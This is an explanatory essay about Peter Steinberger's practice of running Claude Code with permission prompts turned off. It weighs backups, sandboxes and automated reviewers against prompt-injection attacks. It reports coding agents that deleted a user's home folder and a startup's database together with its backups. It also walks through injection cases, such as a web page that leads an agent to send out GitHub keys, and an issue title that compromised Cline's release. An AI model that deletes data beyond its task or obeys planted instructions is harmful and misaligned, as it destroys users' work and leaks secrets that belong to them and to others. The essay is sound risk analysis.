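# Peter Steinberger's "Claude Code Is My Computer" and running AI agents without permission prompts

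## What the essay says and what Steinberger used the agent for

"Claude Code Is My Computer" is a blog post by the software developer Peter Steinberger, published in early June 2025. It is about Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands and change files on its user's machine. Claude Code normally stops for approval before it does either. Steinberger had spent two months running it on an ordinary Mac with that check turned off, and had begun to use it for general computer chores as well as programming. The post started a long argument on the forum Hacker News, which the reader site frontpage reproduces. In a later post, *Don't read this Startup Slop*, Steinberger called "Claude Code Is My Computer" the most popular and influential thing on his website.

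Steinberger comes from rural Austria and founded PSPDFKit, whose software displays PDF files and runs on more than a billion devices, by an interviewer's estimate in the transcript at versolexis.pages.dev. In *Just One More Prompt*, the write-up of a talk in London, he describes burning out after selling the company in 2021 and barely touching a computer for three years. By the spring of 2025 he was programming again, now with AI. One experiment seems to have won him over, according to an interview summary at stellar-moments.pages.dev. He exported a half-finished project as one large text file, had Google's Gemini turn it into a 400-line specification, and gave that to Claude Code with the single instruction "build". Many readers will know him for his later personal agent, Clawdbot, since renamed OpenClaw.

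### How a terminal agent works and what the flag changes

An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model proposes the next action. Claude Code does this in a terminal, a window for typing commands to the operating system. The programmer Simon Willison describes it as letting Claude "run tools in a loop on your own machine".

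The last words of that description distinguish it from a chatbot in a web browser. Browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, so a dubious website usually cannot delete anyone's files. longform.social's *Out of the browser* (2026) explains that the same isolation limits a chatbot, which can write a program but cannot save it to disk, run its tests or record the change in the project's history. A terminal program is not isolated in this way and acts with the rights of the person who started it.

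Those rights let the agent control nearly everything on a computer through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Shell commands can copy and delete files, install software, change system settings, download web pages and start other programs. On a Mac they can also control many graphical applications through AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. In a short note on how to get an AI to control a computer, Arditi points out that shell commands suit a language model far better than screenshots and mouse clicks do, because both the commands and their results are text. Some actions still need a fingerprint or an administrator's password, and macOS has its own permission dialogs. One enthusiastic commenter on Hacker News also mentioned that Claude Code could not yet operate interactive full-screen programs inside the terminal.

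A permission prompt shows the user the command Claude Code is about to run, and Claude Code goes ahead only if the user agrees. By default, "every file write and bash command asks for approval", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (bash is a common shell). The drawback is that users can't start a large job and walk away from it.

Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions flag "disables all permission prompts and lets Claude act freely", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls this unsafe in most situations. The flag gives the agent no new rights, but lets it do without approval what it could already do with its user's approval. In the excerpts in Michael Tsai's *Claude Code Experience* (2025), Steinberger cites Anthropic's advice that the flag is "only for Docker containers with no internet", meaning environments isolated from the rest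 of the machine. He used it on his main system anyway, with hourly backups, and reported no incidents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this no-prompt mode.

### A "universal computer interface"

Steinberger's thesis is that Claude Code has the wrong name. He had expected "a smarter command line for coding tasks" but found what he calls a "universal computer interface that happens to run in text". After a few weeks, he concluded that Claude could "literally do anything" he asked on his computer. From this, he predicts that developers will become "orchestrators" of powerful systems, and that knowing a programming language's syntax will matter less than understanding how the parts of a system fit together.

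"Literally anything" is too strong, for the reasons above. When a commenter took the title literally and objected that the computer was now a rented appliance, useful only while its owner kept paying, Steinberger answered that a little exaggeration makes people curious. But a weaker version of the claim holds up well. An agent that can run shell commands can attempt any job that comes down to a series of them, whether or not anyone would call the job programming. In early 2026 the journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, made the same point, calling the "Code" in the product's name misleading and describing a general-purpose agent for "almost anything on your computer".

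Steinberger describes setting up a new Mac as his breakthrough. He pointed Claude Code at the old Mac's backup disk and told it to restore the dotfiles first (hidden files in which command-line programs keep their settings), then the system preferences and command-line tools, and then to reinstall the software he had from two package managers, Homebrew and npm. The steps aren't hard, but together they require many small commands, each depending a little on the result of the last, and under the default settings Steinberger would have had to sit and approve them.

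A second use is closer to ordinary programming. Developers record changes to their code in batches called commits, usually with a program called git. Steinberger tells Claude Code to "commit everything in logical chunks". It groups related files, writes a description for each group, uploads them and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. Then it watches the automatic builds and tests that run on the server. If one fails, it reads the error messages, edits the code and tries again. He also rates it highly at resolving merge conflicts, which occur when two people change the same lines in different ways. Of all the uses in the post, this one probably suits an agent best, because the server returns a clear pass or fail that the agent can work towards without supervision. However, a bad repair can also pass the tests.

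One Hacker News reader asked whether this was marketing hype or the tool really did it all. Several users replied that they worked the same way, and one posted a video of Steinberger doing it. One viewer thought the work looked "miserable", with endless prompting, testing and tweaking inside someone else's system. Another commenter said all such success stories lacked detail and suspected advertising. Steinberger said that he took no money from Anthropic and used no affiliate links.

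He also used the agent to write the post itself. He dictated to Claude through Wispr Flow, a speech-to-text app, explaining the topic and telling it to read his earlier posts and imitate their style. In 2026 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had talked to his agents so much that he lost his voice for a while. The post also mentions the relief of no longer "wrestling with Markdown formatting". Markdown is a text markup format designed to stay close to plain typing, and when a reader expressed disbelief, Steinberger conceded that the example "isn't the greatest".

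### Was there an easier way?

One commenter objected that Apple already ships a program for moving to a new Mac. Migration Assistant copies accounts, files, settings and applications from an old Mac or its backup. The Eclectic Light Company's *Migrating to a new Mac, and claiming Time Machine backups* (2024) describes a migration from a fast external disk as "surprisingly quick". Steinberger replied that using Migration Assistant breaks iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on the Mac and which he needed for his next project. The commenter answered that the bug does not affect everyone and has a simple fix, and that an improvised migration surely has more bugs than Apple's. Another reader keeps his whole configuration in a public repository and sets up a new computer in about fifteen minutes.

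So the restore shows little about how much time an agent saves, despite Steinberger's enthusiasm. Someone with a prepared script, or without his particular bug, had a faster and more predictable route. But the agent did work out the steps from a loosely worded request and a disk full of old files, with no preparation, which is good evidence for the breadth he claims.

A more general complaint came from a commenter who had tried most of the AI coding tools, still used many of them, and had never had results like these. He wrote that either he was using all of them wrongly or the people raving about them were solving trivial problems. He also asked why a client would pay Steinberger's rate, which he put at $600 an hour, if a $200 monthly subscription did the same work. One user replied that the tools need a lot of context and that framing the problem is a skill. Another pointed to a programming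 interface that the internet company Cloudflare had built with Claude. A third sided with the sceptic, saying that both Claude and Gemini had failed to downgrade a software package on a Linux machine the day before. He put his overall failure rate at about half.

That last case weakens the essay more than the general complaint does. Restoring a Mac and sorting commits are routine jobs, and Steinberger doesn't claim otherwise, but an assistant that did routine jobs reliably would be worth having. Downgrading a package is also routine, and it is exactly the sort of system chore he says Claude Code can do. Two conflicting anecdotes aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

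Steinberger seems to have been wrong about Warp, a rival terminal with its own AI agent. He wrote that it requires approval for each command and has no equivalent of Claude Code's no-prompt mode. A user called this "a lie" and explained that he had added ".*", a pattern that matches any text, to Warp's list of pre-approved commands. Warp's documentation from around that time partly supports the user. Commands on this allowlist always ran without a prompt, but a separate denylist took priority, and anything on it still needed confirmation. The following month's version, Warp's *Agent Permissions*, lists file deletion and network downloads on the default denylist. It also describes a setting called "YOLO" mode that ignores the denylist. Warp users could therefore turn off most of the prompts when Steinberger wrote, and all of them within weeks.

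### The argument over who wrote it

Much of the Hacker News thread was about the post's prose. Steinberger had mentioned in the body that he produced it with Claude, and some readers felt tricked. One argued that readers assume a writer is trying to be truthful and relevant, and that because generated text lacks that aim, there was no more reason to read this post than any other machine output. Another wanted a disclaimer at the top and said he couldn't be bothered to read a post that its author hadn't made the effort to write.

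Steinberger answered that the post had taken him about four hours and more than 50 prompts, which he compared to going back and forth with an editor. Several readers then said he should publish the prompts. He thought they would take an hour to read and make the point less well.

Willison took Steinberger's side and linked to the public record of the drafting, some 70 commits. He cared that a human had checked the text and was ready to "stake their reputation on it". He also claimed that Steinberger had put in much more material than the finished article contained. When asked where the record showed that, he replied that each commit stood for a decision by the author, followed by an edit from the model. That is a fair reply to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show how much material Steinberger put in, because a decision could be anything from a paragraph of new ideas to a request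 to shorten the introduction.

Willison's standard also has a downside for Steinberger. Another commenter asked whether Steinberger vouched for the entire text, in which case sloppy mistakes should lower people's trust in him. If he does, he is responsible for the error about Warp, whether he dictated it or the model supplied it.

Lobsters, a smaller forum for programmers, later banned Steinberger's whole domain as "startup slop", and he names this essay as the trigger. In his response, he says that he writes the posts he cares most about by hand, and that many of the others would not exist without an agent because he would never find the time to turn his notes into articles. He also says that posts that need real work take him half a day each. This post took four hours of prompting, which is about the same, so the agent may have made it more pleasant to write, but it is hard to see that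 the agent saved him any time.

### Does it save time?

Steinberger's largest claimed speedup is in the title of another post on his 2025 list, published in Claude's voice, which says he builds apps "20x Faster with AI". Many other experienced programmers report large gains, though smaller than that. Willison told the June thread that he was not "brave (or foolhardy) enough" to copy the setup. By October he was describing "enormous value" from agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he was also deeply concerned about the risks (*Living dangerously with Claude*, 2025). All of these accounts are self-reports, and there is a specific reason to distrust self-reports here.

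It comes from a randomised trial that ran from February to June 2025, the same months as Steinberger's experiment. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, took 246 real tasks from those projects and randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer. The 95% interval was wide, from about 2% to 40% slower, according to domenic.me, the site of one of the participants.

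This does not show that Steinberger was slower too. METR's participants mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, on large, mature projects they knew well, whereas he was starting new projects and doing chores. In an earlier trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a single complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, again with a wide interval. But the skilled developers in METR's trial were slower with AI and still believed they had been faster, so even a sincere impression of speed can't show that Steinberger was faster.

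The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and in February 2026 it announced that it could not trust the results. Returning developers appeared to take 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons for the distrust, and they fit Steinberger closely. More developers refused to take part because they would not work without AI, and their absence probably makes the tools look less useful than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It could not reliably measure the time spent on each task by people who run several agents at once, as Steinberger does. The team thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year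 earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in birchtree.me's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

Steinberger could be an outlier whom the averages hide. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examined the same data for such people. The overall speed-up was 6%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. That is far below twentyfold, although the keenest users had stopped volunteering for the experiment.

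METR's newest attempt, the pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone an AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is strong evidence that the tools keep improving, at least on a task with a clear score. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much faster a developer is with an agent than without one.

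A reader in India said that $200 a month was out of reach for him, and Steinberger replied that one could get pretty far with much less. Others in the thread mentioned a $100 plan that they never exhausted, or paying by use at roughly $20 for an active hour. At that rate a $200 plan pays for itself after ten hours, and some subscribers used far more than that. When Anthropic announced new weekly limits in July 2025, in a notice that Willison reposted, it mentioned one customer who had used "tens of thousands in model usage" on the $200 plan. Heavy users in 2025 were paying less than their usage cost to provide.

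Steinberger had an advantage over most programmers because his code didn't have to wait for a colleague to review it. He told the Hacker News thread that he was his own boss and ran no critical website. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI assistants and agents, and found that coding productivity rose, while the output of finished software rose by less. With agents, code review was the hold-up, because colleagues took longer to check changes, commented more and sent more of them back. Steinberger later dropped much of his own checking too. On his home page, he describes a later post as explaining "why I stopped reading code and started watching it stream by".

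## What backups can and cannot undo

Steinberger's argument for doing without permission prompts is short. "Yes, a rogue prompt could theoretically nuke my system," he writes in the passage that *Claude Code Experience* reproduces. That is the reason for his hourly backups, which he makes with a program called Arq, and for a complete copy of the disk from another program, SuperDuper. Spelled out, the argument has four premises, the last of which comes from his replies on Hacker News:

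1. The worst that can happen is a wrecked system.
2. The backups can restore a wrecked system.
3. Two months with "zero incidents" show that trouble is rare.
4. If something does go wrong, nobody else bears the cost.

Backups do restore wrecked systems, with a few exceptions. The bigger problem is that a wrecked system isn't the worst outcome.

### Losing files and losing secrets

"Rogue prompt" seems to refer to prompt injection, an attack that Willison named in 2022. A language model receives the user's request, the program's standing instructions and whatever the agent has read as one long text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from other content. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in something an agent is likely to read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. The attack works when an agent reads that material during an ordinary job and the model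 mistakes the planted text for part of its task. The model then proposes an action that serves the attacker, and in no-prompt mode the program carries it out at once.

Willison gives an example from Johann Rehberger, who published a new attack of this kind every day in August 2025. Rehberger wrote a web page containing a request for help with debugging. Reading the page could lead a coding agent called OpenHands to search the machine for GitHub access keys and send them to Rehberger's server.

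An attacker with that much control could also wipe the disk, but would gain much more by copying the keys on it. In the June thread on frontpage, Willison granted that backups protect well against errors that delete data. He worried more about leaks, in which hidden instructions make Claude Code steal account credentials or API keys (passwords that programs use to reach a service) and send them to an attacker. He thought it unlikely that anyone was yet targeting particular individuals this way, but the possibility kept him from trying Steinberger's setup.

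Willison later described the danger as a combination of three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Steinberger's Mac met all three. In August 2026 Willison still worried more about prompt injection than about accidents, although Anthropic had just published tests in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models when a second model checked their actions.

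Steinberger cites but ignores the advice to use the flag only in containers with no internet. That advice deals with both dangers. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide to good practice from April 2025, warned of "data loss, system corruption, or even data exfiltration", and named prompt injection as a cause of the last. A container protects files elsewhere on the machine, and cutting off the internet stops the agent from sending data to a thief. Backups are a reasonable substitute for the container, since a restored file is nearly as good as one that nobody deleted, but they don't replace cutting off the internet because restoring a file can't undo its theft.

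One commenter in the thread thought macOS closed this gap because it keeps passwords in the keychain, which opens only with Touch ID. He wrote that an agent therefore could not send its user's money offshore or order a thousand shoes. He also advised setting spending caps on cloud accounts, which is good advice even for people who don't use agents.

That argument covers the passwords in the keychain but leaves out much of what a programmer's computer holds. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that there is no good way to give an agent everything except the password manager, the bank, the file with the Amazon cloud credentials and the keys in environment variables (settings that the shell passes on to the programs it starts). Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) lists one developer's cloud credentials, GitHub access, SSH keys (files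 that log their holder in to other computers), scripts that connect to private networks and databases, and a browser that is already signed in. For a while after typing the administrator's password, the developer can also run any command as administrator without typing it again. Little of this requires a fingerprint. An online shop that keeps customers signed in may not ask for the password either, so an agent could still order the thousand shoes.

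On a later trip to Morocco, Steinberger sent his agent a voice message, which he had never set it up to handle. By his account on steipete, the agent found his OpenAI key in an environment file on his machine, used it to get the recording transcribed, and replied. He was delighted, but planted instructions could have sent the agent to the same file.

By then Steinberger had changed his mind about the worst case. He had spent six months running OpenAI's agent, Codex, with a similar flag, and reported that "nothing bad ever happened". The worst he could now imagine was that his API keys would leak and cost him "some time and money to recover". He assumed his private pictures were already online somewhere. He agreed with Willison about what was at risk, but not about how much it mattered.

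### Five accidents

How much an agent's mistake matters depends on whether anyone can undo the damage, and several papers classify agents' actions this way. *Revisable by Design* (2026) borrows from database theory, where designers have long paired each step of a long transaction with another step that compensates for it if the transaction fails. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such actions compensatable, and gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The cancellation doesn't unsend the notification. An irreversible action, such as completing a financial settlement, has no such remedy. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that even a compensable action may cause serious harm, or affect other people, before anyone compensates for it.

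A backup returns the files on a disk to an earlier state, so it can restore a deleted home folder, which holds a user's documents, settings and most other personal files. In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. Claude ran a command that deleted three of the project's folders and then "~/", shorthand for the home folder. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis from the log: "I found the problem and it's really bad." The user, who apparently had no backup, wrote of "so much work lost" in a post copied in Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The deleted folder also held the keychain, which Touch ID does not protect from deletion. Hourly snapshots would have limited the loss to an hour's work and the time it takes to restore.

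The June thread began with a similar story. A commenter said he had deliberately given Claude full permissions in Cursor and asked for a to-do app. When Claude could not make some tool call, he said, it wrote and ran a script that deleted his home folder. Another commenter told him to stop trolling, and a third had "major doubts" that the model would do something so stupid. He stood by his account and said he didn't really care, because he backed up everything. Readers also doubted the December story, but if both are true, much the same accident that was a catastrophe for the December user only annoyed the June commenter, which is Steinberger's point about backups.

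A backup helps only if it survives the accident. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and the hosting company, Railway, let a single API call erase the volume without confirmation. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data.

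The same thing could happen on a Mac. An agent with its user's rights can usually write to an external disk that is plugged in, and the job Steinberger describes as his breakthrough began with pointing Claude at the backup disk. The agent could delete a backup on a connected disk, but not one on a disk that has been unplugged and put away. It could also delete online snapshots if the Mac holds a password that can erase them.

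Errors that go unnoticed for months are harder to repair. One critic in the thread accepted that Steinberger could roll back, but said this "only works well for obvious problems that he catches in time". Suppose an agent drops a few rows from a spreadsheet in June and the spreadsheet's owner notices in October. Every snapshot since June contains the damaged file. An older one may still exist, but restoring it would lose four months of good changes, so the owner has to compare the two versions and merge them by hand.

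Language models do make errors of this kind. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long simulated editing jobs from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the best models had corrupted a quarter of a document's content on average, through sparse but severe mistakes. Newer models may do better, and a user who checks the file between edits would catch some of the damage. Programmers are also better off than most people because git records each change separately, so they can reverse one without losing the rest. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it told users they could pre-approve file edits and commits because these are "easy to undo".

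A backup is useless against the theft of an API key, because restoring the owner's files doesn't remove the thief's copy. The owner can cancel the key and issue a new one, but how much this helps depends on how quickly it happens. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build their projects. Nx's *s1ngularity postmortem* describes a script that ran on installation, searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public page on GitHub. More than 2,000 secrets leaked, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*, and the attackers then used stolen GitHub keys to make thousands of private code repositories public. Issuing new keys does not make published code private again. This was ordinary malware that could steal secrets from a machine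 with no agent on it, but a backup is no more help when an agent leaks the key.

A backup can't undo a sent email, and usually the most the sender can do is send another. One commenter made a similar point by suggesting that Steinberger should also start "backing up all relationship states and account balances". Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is one in 125, and a busy agent can take that many actions in a day. Presumably somebody wanted most of those emails sent, but without a permission prompt, the user finds out about the unwanted ones only afterwards.

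### What two clean months can prove

Nobody has measured how often no-prompt mode ends in disaster, so suppose, purely for illustration, that one person would have one disaster in ten years of use. Over Steinberger's two months, the expected number of disasters would be 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.017. If disasters strike at random, the chance of having none is e^(−0.017), or about 98%, so a clean record like his would be likely. But 1,000 people working the same way for two months would expect about 17 disasters in total, and the other 983 or so people could truthfully report no incidents.

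If the risk were ten times greater, at one disaster a year, the chance of a clean two months would fall only to 85%. So a record like Steinberger's barely helps distinguish a risk that many people would accept from one that few would. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only rates above one disaster every three weeks. His later six months lower that limit to one every two months.

The user who lost a home folder in December also had a good record. A commenter on frontpage quotes the user as saying this was their first trouble with "yolo mode" (a nickname for running without prompts), which they had used for as long as coding agents had offered it.

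The same arithmetic also gives Steinberger some support. At the invented rate of one disaster per user every ten years, 100,000 users would have about 27 disasters a day, yet a wiped home folder was still unusual enough to make the news in December 2025. Running without approval is also common. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions let it work with no manual approval in over 40% of sessions. The true rate of disasters is therefore probably lower than the invented one, although people with good backups have little reason to report theirs.

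But these counts include only the accidents that somebody notices. A missing home folder is obvious within minutes. When a key is stolen, the original stays in its file and the computer works as before, so the owner may find out from a bill months later, or never. "Zero incidents" is therefore weak evidence that deletions are rare, which backups cover anyway, and almost no evidence about leaks.

### Who else bears the cost

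The critic who complained about rollbacks also objected to the phrase "calculated risk", writing, "It's just a risk." Steinberger answered, "No risk, no fun." He had no boss and no critical website, and he pointed out that everything he built was open source and verifiable.

Backups are a good answer to a wiped disk in Steinberger's case, since the files are his own to risk. *I ran Claude Code on the server in bypass mode* describes a bolder case, in which a developer uses the same flag on the live server that his users depend on and starts Claude Code with the IS_SANDBOX setting on. He reports shipping faster than ever, with only tiny mistakes, but a more serious mistake would also harm his users.

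Leaks can also harm people other than the user, because a lot of what is on one person's computer belongs to others. The developer at Illuminated Computing has files of secrets from dozens of customers, so won't run Claude in any mode without restrictions. An inbox is full of messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. Steinberger could say in June 2025 that he had no clients to protect, but he must have had correspondents, and he later gave his agent access to his Gmail, contacts and WhatsApp account.

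Working on open-source code isn't a complete defence either, because other people install it. Anyone can inspect the public code, but a thief with the developer's publishing key can release a package that doesn't match it, as the Nx attackers did. Their versions lacked the usual proof of origin, but Nx notes that the package registry still let people install them.

In February 2026 an attack of this kind began with a prompt injection. The maintainers of Cline, a widely used coding agent, used Claude to sort the bug reports that strangers filed on its public project page. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker exploited this setup to obtain Cline's publishing credentials and release an unauthorised version of the program. The sorting agent did not have the credentials, but Willison (2026) explains that the attacker reached them through temporary storage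 that the agent shared with the release process. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, Steinberger's later agent, without asking for it. The maintainers called OpenClaw harmless and found no evidence that user data had leaked. But LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts about 4,000 downloads, and the people who made them had no say in how the maintainers ran their agent.

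## Whether permission prompts protect the user, and what has replaced them

A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop a harmful action before it happens, while a backup helps only afterward. Steinberger gave up the prompts to work faster. How much protection he lost depends on how people respond when a prompt appears.

### Asking, limiting and reviewing

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to share a failing project with a colleague. The agent packs the project folder, which contains a live API key, into one file and proposes to upload it to a public code-sharing site.

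A permission prompt shows the programmer the upload command before it runs. The command names the packed file and the site but doesn't list the file's contents, so the prompt protects the key only if the programmer remembers that the key is in the file or objects to the site.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, and it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. If the agent can't read the file with the key, the key never gets into the package. If the site isn't on the list of permitted addresses, the upload fails. But a sandbox has no information about what the programmer wanted, so it won't stop the agent from uploading the key to a site that the programmer uses every day and has put on the list.

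A reviewer is a second program, usually another language model, that checks each proposed action against the user's request. It can block a public upload that nobody asked for, even to a permitted site. Boredom doesn't make it less careful, as it can a person, but it can still misjudge an action.

The no-prompt flag turns off permission prompts but leaves any sandbox in place. Steinberger had no sandbox, and Claude Code had no automated reviewer in June 2025, so only the model's judgment could have stopped the upload.

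### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The high rate could just mean that the commands were fine, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and a careful user would approve it too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job, so they are willing to refuse things.

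One difference is that a plan describes the job in ordinary language. Most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The sample prompt in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* has the description "Run the test suite", the command "npm test" and a question about whether to proceed. The command runs a script defined elsewhere in the project, which the prompt doesn't show.

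*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a permission prompt can fail. An agent asks to run an ordinary build command, but one of the project's components is malicious, and its build script reads the user's SSH key. Even an expert who studied the prompt would have no reason to refuse. The team collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that gave the user too little information.

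To test people's attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89.0%). Six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

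Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers were in a practice environment, where they probably looked less carefully at commands than they would have if their own work could be deleted. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is harder to attribute to the low stakes, because they stayed the same throughout.

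Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the gap may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

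Prompts did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action individually, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Compared with the standing rules, individual approval blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unwanted actions and the automated reviewer about 14 points more. The difference between those two may be due to chance. Eighteen prompts about everyday matters are also few enough to read, whereas Anthropic says Claude Code users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

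The rules failed mainly because participants often said yes when the system asked for approval. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that got through under the rules, 133 had a person's approval.

Programmers also write rules, mostly to get rid of prompts. By June 2026 almost half of active terminal users had created a rule that pre-approves some shell commands. Many of these rules cover every script in a programming language, which in practice lets the agent run anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue and deadline pressure. The rules are therefore not good evidence that programmers trust the agent.

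Experienced users seem to replace approval with a different kind of supervision. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, roughly half the rate of experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent slightly more often while it is working. Steinberger works in a similar way, but this kind of supervision requires someone to be watching, and a secret key can leave the machine before anyone stops the agent.

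### Access rights instead of approvals

Some developers conclude that prompts are worse than nothing. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Fisher, an engineer at the meeting-notes company Granola, describes approving a script, then a correction to the script, and so on until he was in effect skipping permissions by hand. His alternative is "auth, not approval". A company gives each employee a login, and its services reject requests the employee has no right to make, so the company doesn't read every script its employees run. Fisher would treat an agent the same way. If the key in the uploaded folder could only read test data, leaking it would hardly matter.

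He then imagines two colleagues, Bob, who keeps the prompts on, and Alice, who turns them off. Bob makes him more nervous, because keeping the prompts on suggests that Bob's machine holds credentials he wouldn't trust Claude with, and Bob will eventually approve the wrong command.

Fisher is right about access rights, but it doesn't follow that Alice is safer. He says the flag forces people to set up a working permission system, but nothing in Claude Code requires them to. Steinberger, for example, used the flag for months on a Mac that held his own keys. Alice is safer only if she has restricted what her agent's credentials can do, and Bob could do the same and keep his prompts.

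Access rights are also harder to set up on a laptop than on a company's servers. Alpert explains that desktop operating systems weren't designed to strongly isolate one person's programs from each other. Separate user accounts provide a boundary, but almost everyone does all their work under a single account. A Mac has some narrower protections, such as requiring permission to record the screen, but anyone who wants an agent to operate the whole computer has to grant most of those permissions. Alpert admits that she usually approves commands when asked, so her unease about unrestricted agents is only a weak defence of prompts. She would rather use cloud machines, or a browser that lets her choose which sites an agent can reach.

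People concerned with AI safety also object that colleagues who let agents run unrestricted are setting a bad standard. A user who accepts a small chance of losing some files may still have the same setup a year later, when a more capable agent could do more damage. Norms can change that fast. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says that it is now routine to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have "rejected out of hand" a year earlier. But this is an argument for limiting in advance how much damage an agent could do, and then working as fast as one likes within that limit, which Steinberger could accept without turning on permission prompts.

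### Keeping the speed with less exposure

Willison described the dilemma in October 2025, in a talk at Claude Code Anonymous, a meetup that Steinberger helps organise. He told the audience both that they should always use the flag, which got a cheer, and that they should never use it.

In the first half of the case, he said no-prompt mode felt like "a completely different product". He had asked Claude to get a text-recognition model running on awkward hardware. It took 40 minutes and three more instructions, and he had breakfast while it worked. In the second half, on prompt injection, he argued that anyone who can get text into the model should be assumed to control what the agent does next.

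His answer was to use the flag inside a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. The breakfast job had run in a fresh container. Willison (2025) had announced this plan in *Agentic Coding* in June, after watching the developer Armin Ronacher credit the flag with a huge gain in productivity.

Willison considers it easy to control which files an agent can reach and much harder to control the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that cutting off the network isn't enough by itself, because an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and get back online. In Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the agent can read files but write only in its workspace, and it has no network access by default. In the example, it could pack up the key but not upload it unless the user allowed the site. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by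 84%.

An agent in a sandbox can still delete files in the workspace. Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of them blocking test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some agents then offer to run the failed command again outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off.

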